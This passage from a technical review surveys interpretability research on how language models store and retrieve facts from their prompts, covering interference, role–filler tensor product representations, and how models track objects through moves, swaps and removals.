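The limit doesn't seem to come from the transformer design itself. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a transformer with 5 million parameters directly on the task, and it learned to handle about 3.7 pairs. The power law would predict far less than one, but the two numbers measure different things, so the size of the gap means little. In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) found that a two-layer transformer can learn working-memory tasks perfectly, while much larger pretrained language models still make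 errors on them.

### Interference between facts

Other content in the prompt lowers these numbers further. With eight pairs, median recall in Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests was 54 percent, and 256 tokens of unrelated filler before the question lowered it to 20 percent. The models with higher capacity were not consistently less affected.

Competing facts about the same thing are a more direct test. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates that replaced old values with new ones for the same keys, then asked for the latest value. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of old values, in models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), accuracy also declines when the text length is fixed and only the number of keys grows. Llama 4 Maverick went from almost 100 percent with two keys to below 5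 percent with 46. Model size predicted resistance to interference, but context window length did not. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, compared questions about the first and the latest value in 39 models and found that interference impairs recall of the first value less.

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) used N-back, a task from psychology, to investigate where such errors arise. The model reads a series of letters and judges whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. The hard cases are lures, where the same letter appears one place away from the correct position. With *N* = 2, the median model of 15 wrongly reported a match for 79 percent of lures and 4 percent of other non-matches.

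Errors may occur because attention lands on the wrong letter, or because traces of other letters distort the decision even when attention lands on the right one. When models missed a true match, the important attention heads attended elsewhere in only 7 to 16 percent of cases. Sharpening those heads' attention raised sensitivity, a measure of how well the model separates matches from non-matches, by a median of 0.05. Removing half of the letter identity from all the other items raised it by 0.60, and for Qwen2.5-14B with *N* = 3, sensitivity rose from 1.60 to 3.38.

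The results for lures are less clear, because the heads did mostly attend to the lure. Gong points out that heads which search by content would do this, and that the activations still record how far back the matching letter was. The model makes little use of that information. N-back requires a yes-or-no judgement about a match, whereas a question about Bob requires copying a word, so the results may not carry over. But they do show that a model can locate the right item and still answer wrongly because of the others.

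### What overlap means for the claim that facts are separate

A model can confuse facts because it stores them blended together, or because it stores them separately but can't select the right one. The swaps by Gur-Arieh and colleagues mostly concern the second problem. They change the query state but not the stored facts, so a model that returns the eleventh fact when the signal points to the tenth may well have stored both intact.

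Facts are not stored entirely separately either. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* gave two entities a colour each in reality and another in a painting, then used a probe to try to read the colours from the position of one entity. That entity's own colours were only slightly easier to read there than the other's, by 0.07 in Qwen and 0.09 in Pythia, and the advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. If the facts were stored entirely separately, the other entity's colours should not be this easy to read there, though what a probe can read may have no effect on the model's answer.

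The lexical signal is also evidence against purely abstract tags. If the model can find the position of "tea" by searching for "Tim", then that position holds some information about Tim himself, not only a tag that matches his. Editing only the order signal of a fact leaves this information in place, so the model gets conflicting signals. In short lists, the model follows the order signal, and the edit looks like a clean recombination. The partial shifts of attention that Lee and colleagues produced with single edits suggest that this may not happen in the middle of a long list.

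It is less clear whether distinctness fades gradually or breaks at some point. If models had a fixed number of slots, recall should hold until the slots were full, but Wang and Sun saw a steady decline with no plateau. Chattaraj and Raj, however, found that at high interference models split into those that still recall the latest value and those whose recall collapses. Blurring should produce errors near the correct position, and the errors that Gur-Arieh and colleagues provoked did cluster there. But when models in Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests named the wrong task, it belonged to a neighbouring pair no more often than chance. The prompts differed in many ways, including the filler before the question, so these results may not contradict each other. Still, the bell curve in the equation describes models whose signals an experimenter has set against each other, and it may not describe the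 errors models make without that intervention.

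## The view that facts are stored as fillers of roles

Tags, ordinal numbers and mixed signals all explain how a model might find the right fact, but not what role each item plays in it. If a binding ID marks Alice and Bob as belonging together, "Alice loves Bob" and "Bob loves Alice" give the same result, with tag 1 on both names. Order of mention separates these two sentences, but not "Bob loves Alice" from "Bob is loved by Alice", where Bob comes first both times. Tags for people are also ambiguous when one person has several relations. If Alice was born in Peru and lives in France, both countries carry her tag.

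An alternative view is that models store facts as roles and fillers. A role is a position in a structure, such as the one who loves, and a filler is whatever occupies it. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way to store such pairs in a vector, called the tensor product representation, in 1987 and at greater length in 1990. He was proposing how to design networks, but McCoy and colleagues argue that ordinary networks learn this representation through training.

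### Multiplying fillers by roles

Each filler has a vector *f* and each role a vector *r*. To bind a pair, multiply every number in one vector by every number in the other. The result is a grid of numbers, the tensor product *f* ⊗ *r*. A whole structure is the sum of its pairs:

*h* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ.

On this view, "Alice loves Bob" is represented as Alice ⊗ lover + Bob ⊗ loved, and "Bob loves Alice" as Bob ⊗ lover + Alice ⊗ loved. The difference between them is (Alice − Bob) ⊗ (lover − loved), which is zero only if the two people or the two roles have the same vector.

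Getting a filler back is called unbinding. It uses a dual vector *u*ⱼ, which has a dot product of 1 with role *j* and 0 with every other role:

*h u*ⱼ = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (*r*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ) = *f*ⱼ.

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) show in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* that fillers can be recovered exactly whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

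But the roles have to be specific enough to tell facts apart. With only "lover" and "loved", the prompt "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves Dan." puts Alice and Carol in the same role, and unbinding that role returns Alice + Carol. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example with John, Mary, Bill and Sally has the same problem. One solution is a role with two parts, one for the fact or entity and one for the place within it. Each part can have its own vector, and multiplying the two gives the role, so the model doesn't need a new basic vector for every combination.

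The roles in "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." could be "Alice's home" and "Bob's home". Let France be the vector (2, 1) and Thailand (1, 3). The table shows the arithmetic for two pairs of role vectors, one orthogonal (at right angles) and one overlapping.

| | Orthogonal roles | Overlapping roles |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's home | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Bob's home | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
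| Stored grid *h*, first row | 0.4, 2.2 | 2.6, 0.8 |
| Stored grid *h*, second row | −1.8, 2.6 | 2.8, 2.4 |
| *h* times Alice's role | (2, 1) | (2.6, 2.8) |
| Dual vector for Alice's role | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, −0.75) |
| *h* times the dual vector | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

With orthogonal roles, each role is its own dual. None of the four stored numbers is specific to Alice, but multiplying them by her role gives exactly France. With overlapping roles, the same multiplication gives France plus 0.6 times Thailand. This blend is closer to Thailand (a distance of 1.6) than to France (1.9), so a network that picked the nearest country would answer wrongly.

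The dual vector removes the interference but can amplify noise in *h*. For two role vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the dual has length 1/sin θ, and noise can grow by up to that factor. The factor is 1.25 here, but about 7 for role vectors with a cosine of 0.99. If a third person is added to the prompt and the role vectors still have only two numbers each, some interference is unavoidable, because three vectors in a plane can't be linearly independent.

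### How a product differs from an added tag

Feng and Steinhardt's formula adds a tag to each country. This works because each country has its own token position, so the sums stay separate. If a model adds both tagged countries into one vector, it gets France + tag 1 + Thailand + tag 2, and swapping the tags gives the same sum. Multiplying each country by its tag before adding preserves the pairings, so one vector can hold several pairs.

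When a country moves from the first fact to the second, its activation changes by *b*(2) − *b*(1) under added tags, whatever the country is, but by *f* ⊗ (*r*₂ − *r*₁) under products, which is different for France and Thailand. A mean intervention applies one average change to every country, so it should be exact for added tags and only approximate for products. The near-perfect reversals in LLaMA-30b therefore favour addition at those tokens, although a product could come close to the same result if the vectors for all countries had a lot in common.

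### A transformer built to use roles

Smolensky and colleagues proved that a transformer can use roles, which isn't obvious given that attention works by comparing queries with keys. They wrote symbolic programs as lists of rules, each with a condition and an action, and built a working transformer by compiling the programs directly into its weights, without training.

In the main task, the network must infer a pattern from one example and apply it to new material. For instance, if the example turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)", the network should turn "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The patterns can also be strings of nonsense symbols, so that knowing English doesn't help.

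Role structure fits attention well. Let a query and a key each be a sum of role–filler pairs, with orthogonal roles and all vectors of length 1. If the query and key specify the same *m* roles and each sum is divided by √*m*, then

*q* · *k* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ · *f*′ᵢ.

The score reaches 1 only when the fillers match in every role. A query with "Alice" in the entity role and "born in" in the relation role would score 1 against a key at "Peru". If the vectors for "born in" and "lives in" are orthogonal, the same query would score only 0.5 against a key at "France", because only the entity matches. One comparison therefore checks both the entity and the relation, which a tag for Alice alone could not do.

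The rule language is Turing universal, so it can express any computation a computer can perform. But the compiled network differs somewhat from a normal transformer because it has only attention layers, and these make discrete choices. Smolensky and colleagues also state that the result concerns what such networks can compute, not whether they can learn to do so. Only trained models can provide evidence that training produces anything similar.

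### A grid of entities and relations

Dai and colleagues found a grid of entity numbers and relation numbers in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B that looks like a set of two-part roles. Their texts describe three entities with four relations each. In one set of texts, every person has a city where they were born, one where they live, one they love and one they dislike.

A regression using two to five directions in layer 15 activations predicted both numbers almost perfectly. The relation number seems to depend on the kind of relation, not just its place in the sentence. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the attributes of the second and third entities, a projection fitted to the shuffled texts still predicted the numbers in the originals with an *R*² of about 0.8. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", also had similar representations, so this coordinate encodes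 more than a count.

Then they edited the activations. Their questions show the relation by example instead of naming it: "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The model has to work out that Sean lives in Perm and look up where Jose lives. Moving the activation at the example city one step along the relation direction lowered the score of the right answer and raised the score of the city linked to Jose by the next relation. Moving the activation at the query entity one step along the entity direction had the matching effect. Large changes within this small set of directions also ruined the model's accuracy, while changes in random directions had little effect. The steering results are changes in scores, so they don't show how often the model's answer would switch.

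These experiments give good evidence that roles have two parts, but not that the model combines those parts by multiplication. The attributes would also form a grid if the model added one vector for the entity's number and another for the relation's number.

The grid also carries over only partly from one subject to another. A projection fitted to texts about cities, for example, predicted the numbers in texts about other subjects with uneven success. Dai and colleagues improved this by shifting the activations for each cell *c* of the grid by

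Δ(*c*) = E[*h*(*c*) in the first subject − *h*(*c*) in the second].

They conclude that different subjects have the same structure at different locations. That may be right, but the formula gives each cell its own shift, so each cell's average lands in the correct place by construction. Using a single shift for all twelve cells would be a harder test.

### Fitting the formula to activations

Two papers from August 2026 test the tensor product formula itself. In both, researchers specify which fillers and roles each input contains, then train the vectors so that

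*ĥ* = *W* vec(Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

comes as close as possible to the model's activation. Here "vec" writes the grid out as one long vector, and *W* and *b* map it to the size of the model's own vectors.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as roles. The formula explained over 90 percent of the variance in embedding models, which summarise a text in one vector, and over 60 percent in three language models, where they used the activation at the final full stop. They attribute the difference to training, since language models are not trained to summarise a text at its full stop.

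They also derived several known properties of activations from the formula. Replacing the subject of a sentence should change the vector by *W* vec((*f*_new − *f*_old) ⊗ *r*_subject), whatever the rest of the sentence contains. In ModernBERT, an embedding model, the measured changes for the same replacement were similar across sentences (average cosine 0.89) and even closer to the predicted change (0.94). However, a model that added a separate vector for every word in every position, with no shared role vector, would also show the same change across sentences, so this result is not specific evidence for the product.

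McCoy and colleagues also put the fitted vectors back into the model. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python and English grammar, they replaced GPT-OSS-20b's activations for the variable parts of the input with the formula's output at every layer. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's. The best version represented each earlier word at every later token, in a role that depended on both tokens. Versions in which each token represented only itself did worse.

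A role may be as simple as a word's position in a sentence. McCoy and colleagues also fitted the activations of seven language models at the full stops after sentences with varied grammar. Roles based on a word's distance from both ends of the sentence fitted better than roles based on syntax. At those tokens, the models mostly represent the words in order.

### Editing one role at a time

McCoy and colleagues also edited single filler-role pairs in GPT-OSS's activations to test whether the model uses this structure. To move "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, they subtracted the fitted vector for "polite" as an object adjective and added the one for "polite" as a subject adjective. They counted the edit as a success if the model answered as though it had read the changed sentence.

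| Edit | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 97.8 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0 |
| Change which variable a function uses | 96 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0 |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2 |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8 |
| Average of all 31 kinds of edit | 90.3 |

This is strong evidence of recombination. The Python edits most resemble facts like Bob's home, because a line such as x = ["U", "C"] links a name to its contents. A follow-up experiment showed that the grammar edits depended on more than word order. Edits that respected sentence structure worked, while edits that respected only linear order mostly failed.

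The edits cover many tokens, unlike the swaps in LLaMA-30b. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the changed word's own token, changing a filler worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less well, so information about structure seems to be spread over later tokens. This is a problem for the simple view that each fact is stored in one place. The Python prompts also define only two lists, so it is unclear whether such edits would change only the intended fact among twenty similar ones.

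### Separate subspaces or one joint code

If roles are orthogonal, each role–filler pair has its own subspace, and an edit in one subspace doesn't change the others. A network could instead use a separate direction for each combination of facts, such as one for "Alice in France and Bob in Thailand" and another for "Alice in France and Bob in Peru". In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of representation training produces.

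Researchers trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. At every step, each process emits a symbol, and the five symbols together determine one of 432 tokens. The network receives only the token, with no indication that it combines five symbols. To predict well, the network has to track the state of every process, which takes two dimensions per process. A factored code needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while a joint code for all combinations of states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

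The networks learned the factored code. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in their activations, where a joint code would have needed 135. The subspaces for different processes were nearly orthogonal. Larger networks with ample room for the joint code gave similar results.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. Because the input doesn't show which tokens are random, the best estimates of the five processes become correlated, and a factored code loses some of that information. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. At higher noise levels, the activations later expanded into more dimensions and the networks' predictions improved. This suggests that transformers are biased toward factored representations even when these make predictions less accurate.

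The term "tensor product" is confusing here because Shai and colleagues use it for the joint code, which multiplies the states of different parts together. Smolensky's formula multiplies each filler by its own role and then adds the pairs, so it is a factored code. A factored code would need far fewer dimensions for facts in a prompt. With five people and 20 possible countries for each, there are 3.2 million combinations, but a factored code needs only 5 × 19 = 95 dimensions.

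Still, the five processes are the same in every training sequence, so the weights can reserve a subspace for each of them. Bob may appear in only one prompt, so a model has to assign a place to facts about him while processing that prompt. These experiments don't test whether it can. They also measure the geometry of the activations without editing a subspace to see how that changes the network's behavior.

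### Would the formula fit anything?

Because its fillers, roles and linear map are all trainable, the formula is flexible enough that it might fit a network that doesn't compute with roles at all. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) gives a clear example of this risk.

Lee and colleagues studied OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Earlier researchers had found that linear probes can read the state of the board from the model's activations. The board is like a prompt with 64 facts, in which each square is a role and its filler is "mine", "opponent's" or "empty". Ordinary probes need a direction for each of the 192 combinations. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that has one vector *r* per square and one vector *f* per filler, and scores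 each combination as *r*ᵀ*Bf*, where *B* is a matrix computed from the activation. This probe reached 99 percent accuracy with 58 percent as many parameters as the ordinary probes. Compressing the ordinary probes to the same size by a standard method gave only 85 percent accuracy.

The structured probe's accuracy is not enough to show that the model uses roles, because the probe also reached 99 percent accuracy on an artificial code that has no vector for a square or a colour. Lee and colleagues made this code by drawing a random vector for each of the 192 combinations of square and colour, then adding up the 64 that apply to a board.

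Interventions didn't settle the matter either, because editing the board through the structured probe and through the ordinary probes both changed OthelloGPT's predicted moves almost perfectly. The structured probes for OthelloGPT and for the random code did differ in their geometry. In the probe for OthelloGPT, about 60 percent of a square's nearest neighbours among the square vectors were its real neighbours on the board. Distances in rows and columns explained 54 percent of the variance in similarity between squares, compared with 24 percent for the random code. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign of real structure, but they decline to claim that the model represents the board as a tensor product.

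A similar worry applies to added tags. If every filler and role vector has an extra 1 at the end, their product contains *f* and *r* as well as *f* ⊗ *r*, and the linear map *W* can keep only *f* and *r* and return *f* + *r*. A country with an added tag is therefore a special case of the formula, so a good fit at a single token can't distinguish an added tag from a product of filler and role.

McCoy and colleagues have two good replies to the charge that their formula is too flexible. One is that it often fails. For small networks that manipulate lists of letters, using a letter's neighbours as its role did worse than a scheme based on position, even though it allows 729 roles and the position scheme only 21. A scheme that ignores position failed on tasks where order matters, but it fitted networks that sort letters alphabetically, where the order of the input is irrelevant.

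The better reply is to test the formula on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues fitted it without certain pairs, such as the letter C in third place, and then used it to build the vectors for inputs that contain them. If a network stores each pair as an indivisible unit, the other pairs carry no information about the missing ones. With *n* missing pairs, the best strategy is then to guess their arrangement, which succeeds with probability 1/*n*!. The formula did far better than that for nearly all the networks. The exceptions were one kind of small transformer, trained to interleave letters, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. On artificial networks whose structure the researchers knew in advance, the formula generalised only when the network combined roles and fillers systematically.

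This test addresses the problem that the Othello control exposed. In the random code, the vector for a piece on one square carries no information about the vector for the same piece on another square, so the formula should fail on unseen pairs. The test is less decisive against added tags, which would pass it at any token that holds a single pair. But added tags can't explain the results at the full stops, because a sum of words and tags would not preserve which word was where.

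The replies support a claim about how the vectors are organised. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that transformers compute tensor products, and they point out that several other binding schemes become special cases of the formula once it includes a linear map. A detailed set of roles can also fit a network that uses a simpler set, so a successful fit doesn't show which roles the model uses.

McCoy and colleagues also trained a decoder to reconstruct sentences with varied grammar from GPT-OSS's middle-layer activation at the full stop, and it got 71 percent exactly right. When they gave the same decoder the formula's approximations of those activations, it got 96 percent right. They conclude that the model has a symbolic structure with noise on top, and that the formula removes the noise. But the formula starts from the correct words in the correct roles, so some of the improvement could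 come from restoring information that the model's own vector had lost.

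## The view that facts are assembled only when a question needs them

A model might write tags, addresses or role–filler pairs into its activations as it reads. Another view is that it writes much less than this. On this view, each sentence leaves information at its own tokens, and the model collects and combines the relevant pieces only when a question makes clear which they are. Until then, it holds no up-to-date set of facts.

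Prompts whose facts change test this view better than prompts whose facts stay fixed. If Bob lives in Thailand throughout, the activation at "Thailand" is correct whether it is part of a running record or only encodes that one sentence. When a fact changes, however, the later sentence cannot alter the activations of the earlier one. Take the prompt "The apple is in Box A. The key is in Box B. Move the apple to Box B." The activations in the first sentence still link the apple with Box A after the move. A model that maintains a running record must therefore write a new entry somewhere after the move, before it reads any question, while a model that assembles facts only when a question needs them does not have to.

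| Test at the full stop after the move | Maintained state | Late gathering |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the contents of Box B | apple and key | at most the apple, which the last sentence mentions |
| Probe for the contents of Box A | nothing | no reliable answer |
| Replace the activation with one from a prompt that has the same last sentence but leaves other contents in the boxes | answers about all boxes change | answers stay the same |

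### What models answer when objects move

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, introduced the test that most later work uses. Each prompt described the contents of seven boxes, then up to 12 changes that added, removed or moved objects. The model then had to list what was in one box. The models tested are all long out of date. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents. GPT-3.5 did better than guessing from the objects mentioned with that box, and was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to the same box.

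Kim and Schuster also re-examined an earlier study in which a probe had read the contents of beakers from a model's activations with about 75 percent accuracy. In most of the test cases, the beaker had not changed or had just been emptied, so the probe could succeed without any tracking. In the remaining 12.4 percent of cases, its accuracy was 3.1 percent. A probe that reads only the initial state can therefore seem to show that the model keeps an updated one.

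### Probing for a running record

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the box task to study Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Their prompts end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", and they trained linear probes on the activation at the final "the". One set of probes predicted which box each object was in. In CodeLlama, these were right less than 30 percent of the time for objects that the prompt mentions, where chance is about 12 percent. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence, and these were right almost 90 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent.

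This result alone doesn't rule out a running record, because a model with a record of every box might copy only the relevant entry to the last token. Probing earlier tokens is more informative. Tang and colleagues probed the full stop after the last change and got worse results than at the final "the". They also probed the box labels in the sentences that describe changes, where a model could store the box's new contents. Those probes detected only 29 percent of the objects in the box in CodeLlama and 51 percent in Llama-3.1-70B, and at least 85 percent of the objects they predicted were not in it. But the researchers probed these labels only at the last layer, and later tokens can use a record only if it is in an earlier layer.

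They also checked whether the model applies the changes one at a time after reading the question. If it does, the box's contents before the last change should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. They did not find this in CodeLlama or Llama-3.1-70B, which suggests that the models combine the changes in parallel.

The probes ran on prompts without worked examples, and the models often failed on these. Llama-3.1-70B listed a box's contents exactly right in only 29 percent of cases after one change to that box. With two worked examples in the prompt, the figure was 91 percent. A model that cannot do the task may well lack a running record, so it would be useful to repeat the probes in the setting where the model succeeds. (In stories about people who carry objects around, Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, found a similar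 gap between what a single sentence's activation reveals and what a decoder can work out from all of them.)

### Adding and removing objects

Tang and colleagues also investigated how a model gets the right answer without a running record. They studied sentences that add an object, such as "Put the watch into Box 1", using the method that Prakash and colleagues had applied to fixed lists. They found four groups of attention heads with the same functions as those found there. In CodeLlama, the heads that attach an added object to its box were mostly different from those that attach an original one, but the researchers could swap the two sets with little loss. The circuits for added and original objects also passed on order of mention along the same directions in the residual stream. The model thus seems to store an added fact much like an original one, without merging the two into a new list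 for the box.

Removal works differently. The researchers compared each removed object's logit (the raw score from which the model computes its probability) with and without the sentence that removes it. In CodeLlama, that sentence raised the scores of most objects in the prompt but raised the removed object's score much less, so the removed object fell in the ranking. It also fell, though less far, when the question was about a different box. This suggests that the model marks the object as removed in general, rather than from one particular box.

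To test this, they trained probes to detect whether an object was in a box, had been removed from it, or had never been in it, and then erased the directions the probes relied on. Erasing these directions at the object's own token in early layers made CodeLlama list the removed object again. Erasing them at the box label did not, even though probes could detect the removal more easily there.

Each object occurs only once in the original box task, so the task cannot reveal this shortcut. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three kinds of prompt in which a general removal mark should cause errors. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

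| Prompt | Question | CodeLlama-13B (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 | 84 | 49 |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 | 56 | 27 |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | Box 0 | 62 | 1 |

Erasing the mark brought the object back in 59 to 74 percent of failures of the first two kinds. The first kind of prompt is a little unfair, since a person might also assume that the instruction named the wrong box. The pill prompt is a cleaner test of whether facts are separate, because it changes one fact about a pill and the model often loses another. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made the third error, so it must have some way of accounting for later changes.

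For "Move the apple to Box B", CodeLlama seems to combine both methods by putting a removal mark on "apple" and a link to the apple at "Box B". If the mark applied everywhere at full strength, the model could never output that the apple is in Box B, so the new link must be able to outweigh the mark.

### Following a swap

Oh and Demberg studied what happens when one sentence overwrites two facts at once. Their prompt puts a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, tells the model to swap the items of Boxes R and S, and asks what Box R contains. A model that maintained a state would attach the sock to Box R as soon as it read about the swap. Oh and Demberg argue that the model instead keeps the original tags and redirects the lookup, which they call "retrieval conditioned rebinding". If boxes *i* and *j* have traded contents, a question about the box with tag *k* leads the model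 to the object with tag

ρ(*k*) = *j* if *k* = *i*; *i* if *k* = *j*; and *k* otherwise.

Box R has tag 1, which the swap redirects to 2, and the object with tag 2 is the sock.

They first used interchange interventions to trace the information in Gemma2-9B. Information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the last token, while information about the boxes had its effect mainly from the swap sentence onwards. They then looked for the attention heads involved, again using Prakash and colleagues' method. In the resulting circuit, some heads pass on which boxes were swapped, others use this to find the right earlier box, and heads at the last token look up that box's tag and fetch the object.

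The heads that look up the tag determine which position the model attends to, but not the content at that position. When Oh and Demberg copied only these heads' attention patterns from a prompt with the boxes in a different order, the logit of the object at the newly indicated position rose by 6.79. In a control, the logit of an object that appeared only in the other prompt rose by just 0.26.

The table shows how often the right object got a higher score than the other two, so chance is about 33 percent.

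| Model | Heads in the circuit | Whole model (%) | Circuit alone (%) | Random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 38 of 672 | 100 | 89 | 34 |
| Gemma3-12B | 83 of 768 | 100 | 91 | 38 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 71 | 71 | 34 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 99 | 84 | 38 |

These few heads explain most of the models' choices but less of their confidence. In Gemma2-9B, the right object's average lead over the others was 8.87 in the whole model and 2.76 in the circuit.

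Oh and Demberg also looked for an updated state directly. They replaced the activation at the full stop after the swap with one from a prompt that had a different outcome, then asked the model about each box. If that activation held a complete updated state, replacing it should have shifted the answers for all three boxes, but it shifted the answer for only one. Replacing the activation at the end of the question had a stronger effect, but both views predict that, because the model may already have found the answer by then.

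This is good evidence that the model doesn't store a complete record at that full stop, though it could spread one over several tokens of the swap sentence. The direct route from "sock" to the answer is weaker evidence, because a model could keep an up-to-date list of which box goes with which tag and still fetch the word from its original mention, as in the lookback mechanism.

### Old values that stay active

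If models don't rewrite facts, outdated values should remain in the activations and compete with current ones. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) found this in eight models reading dialogues in which a user changes a request. Linear probes could read both the old and new values where the user mentioned them, with at least 87 percent accuracy. But just before the model acted, probes for which value was current scored only 48 to 59 percent, where chance is 50. Blocking access to a value's original mention reduced the model's preference for that value most when the value was current, but the effect was still substantial after the user had replaced the value.

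The largest models still chose the current value in 76 to 82 percent of the cases that the probe got wrong, so the probe's failure doesn't show that the models lacked the information. They must have either represented which value was current in a way the probe missed or worked it out afterwards.

Competition between values also explains many errors. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a series of updates to one variable and asked for the latest value. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the same variable. In a related test with dialogues, a probe at the answer position gave the current value an average probability of 85 percent even when the model answered with an old one, so the right value was available to the model but not selected.

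An experiment on the small model Pythia-160M suggests that this selection is not final once the model has read an update. In cases where the model failed, Guo and colleagues replaced the attention key at the update with one from a successful run. This corrected 93 percent of the failures when the question came immediately after the update, but only 9 percent when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came in between.

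Written reasoning helps, as one would expect if the model has to work out the current state when it needs it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had Qwen3-8B manage files whose locks changed during the task. When it answered directly, 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete files broke the rules on locked files, compared with about 2 percent when it reasoned before each action. The benefit remained when they deleted its earlier reasoning from the prompt. But reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty. In logs with 2,048 operations, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave the current state correctly in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, though both were right in all 40 when the prompt stated the final state. Newer models have since overtaken these two.

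One result conflicts with the strict view that models gather facts only when a question needs them. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tests corrections such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the first sentence still biased the answer towards Thursday. In six models, this bias survived when the researchers blocked the answer's attention to the first sentence, and disappeared only when they blocked all later tokens from attending to it. The old value must therefore have reached the answer through later tokens, including the correction. This shows that models carry information forward before a question, though here the information was out of date.

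### Transformers that do maintain a state

The design of transformers favors assembling facts only when a question needs them, because it limits how long they can keep updating a state. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write a maintained state as *s*ₜ = *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the new input. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so each new state has to be in a deeper layer than the last, and a long series of changes can use up the layers. Shallow layers at later tokens also can't use a state that the model finishes computing in a deep layer.

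But transformers can avoid going through the changes one at a time. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the arrangement after every step. Many learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so that the activation at step *t* in layer *l* covers the last 2ˡ steps:

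*h*ₜ,ₗ = *a*₍ₜ₋₂ˡ₊₁₎ ⋯ *a*ₜ.

If a model combines neighboring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, eight rearrangements need three layers instead of eight. This works because grouping doesn't change the result, so (*a*₀*a*₁)(*a*₂*a*₃) equals *a*₀*a*₁*a*₂*a*₃. Probes and interchange interventions both supported this account. In deeper layers, probes could read the arrangement for exponentially longer sequences, and the model stopped depending on activations from increasingly long stretches at the start of the sequence. Other models first worked out whether the total number of two-object swaps was odd or even, then found the remaining information about the arrangement in a similar way. Li and colleagues found no model that simulated the changes step by step.

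So a transformer can compute a current state as it reads, at least for this task. But its training made this necessary, because the model had to output the arrangement after every step and could not delay this computation until a question came. The same is true of OthelloGPT, which has to predict a legal move after every move. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as updating a register of facts. Predicting ordinary text requires a current state much less often. For example, the next word after "Move the apple to Box B." rarely depends on what is in every other box. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in natural language.

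### How much this conflicts with tags and addresses

The two views conflict little over facts that don't change. A model that gathers facts late still needs information at each token linking an object to its box, and both main studies found that models write this information while reading. The swap circuit uses the original tags, and the circuit for added objects uses order of mention. The removal mark is also a kind of tag, though it is attached to an object rather than a fact.

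Researchers disagree about whether these traces form a current set of facts. After a swap, the tags at the original sentences are out of date, and the model needs an extra step to get from the question to the right tag. Evidence from the box tasks favours the view that models gather facts late, but these tasks may encourage them to do so. Tang and colleagues point out that their sentences name every object that moves, so the model can find the object without knowing what was in the box. An instruction to move "the contents of Box A" is harder to defer, because the model must work out what Box A contained at that moment. Kim and Schuster found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on such prompts fell quickly towards chance as changes accumulated. Stories may also differ from lists of operations. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) argues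 that the box task's procedural format made tracking look harder for models than it is.

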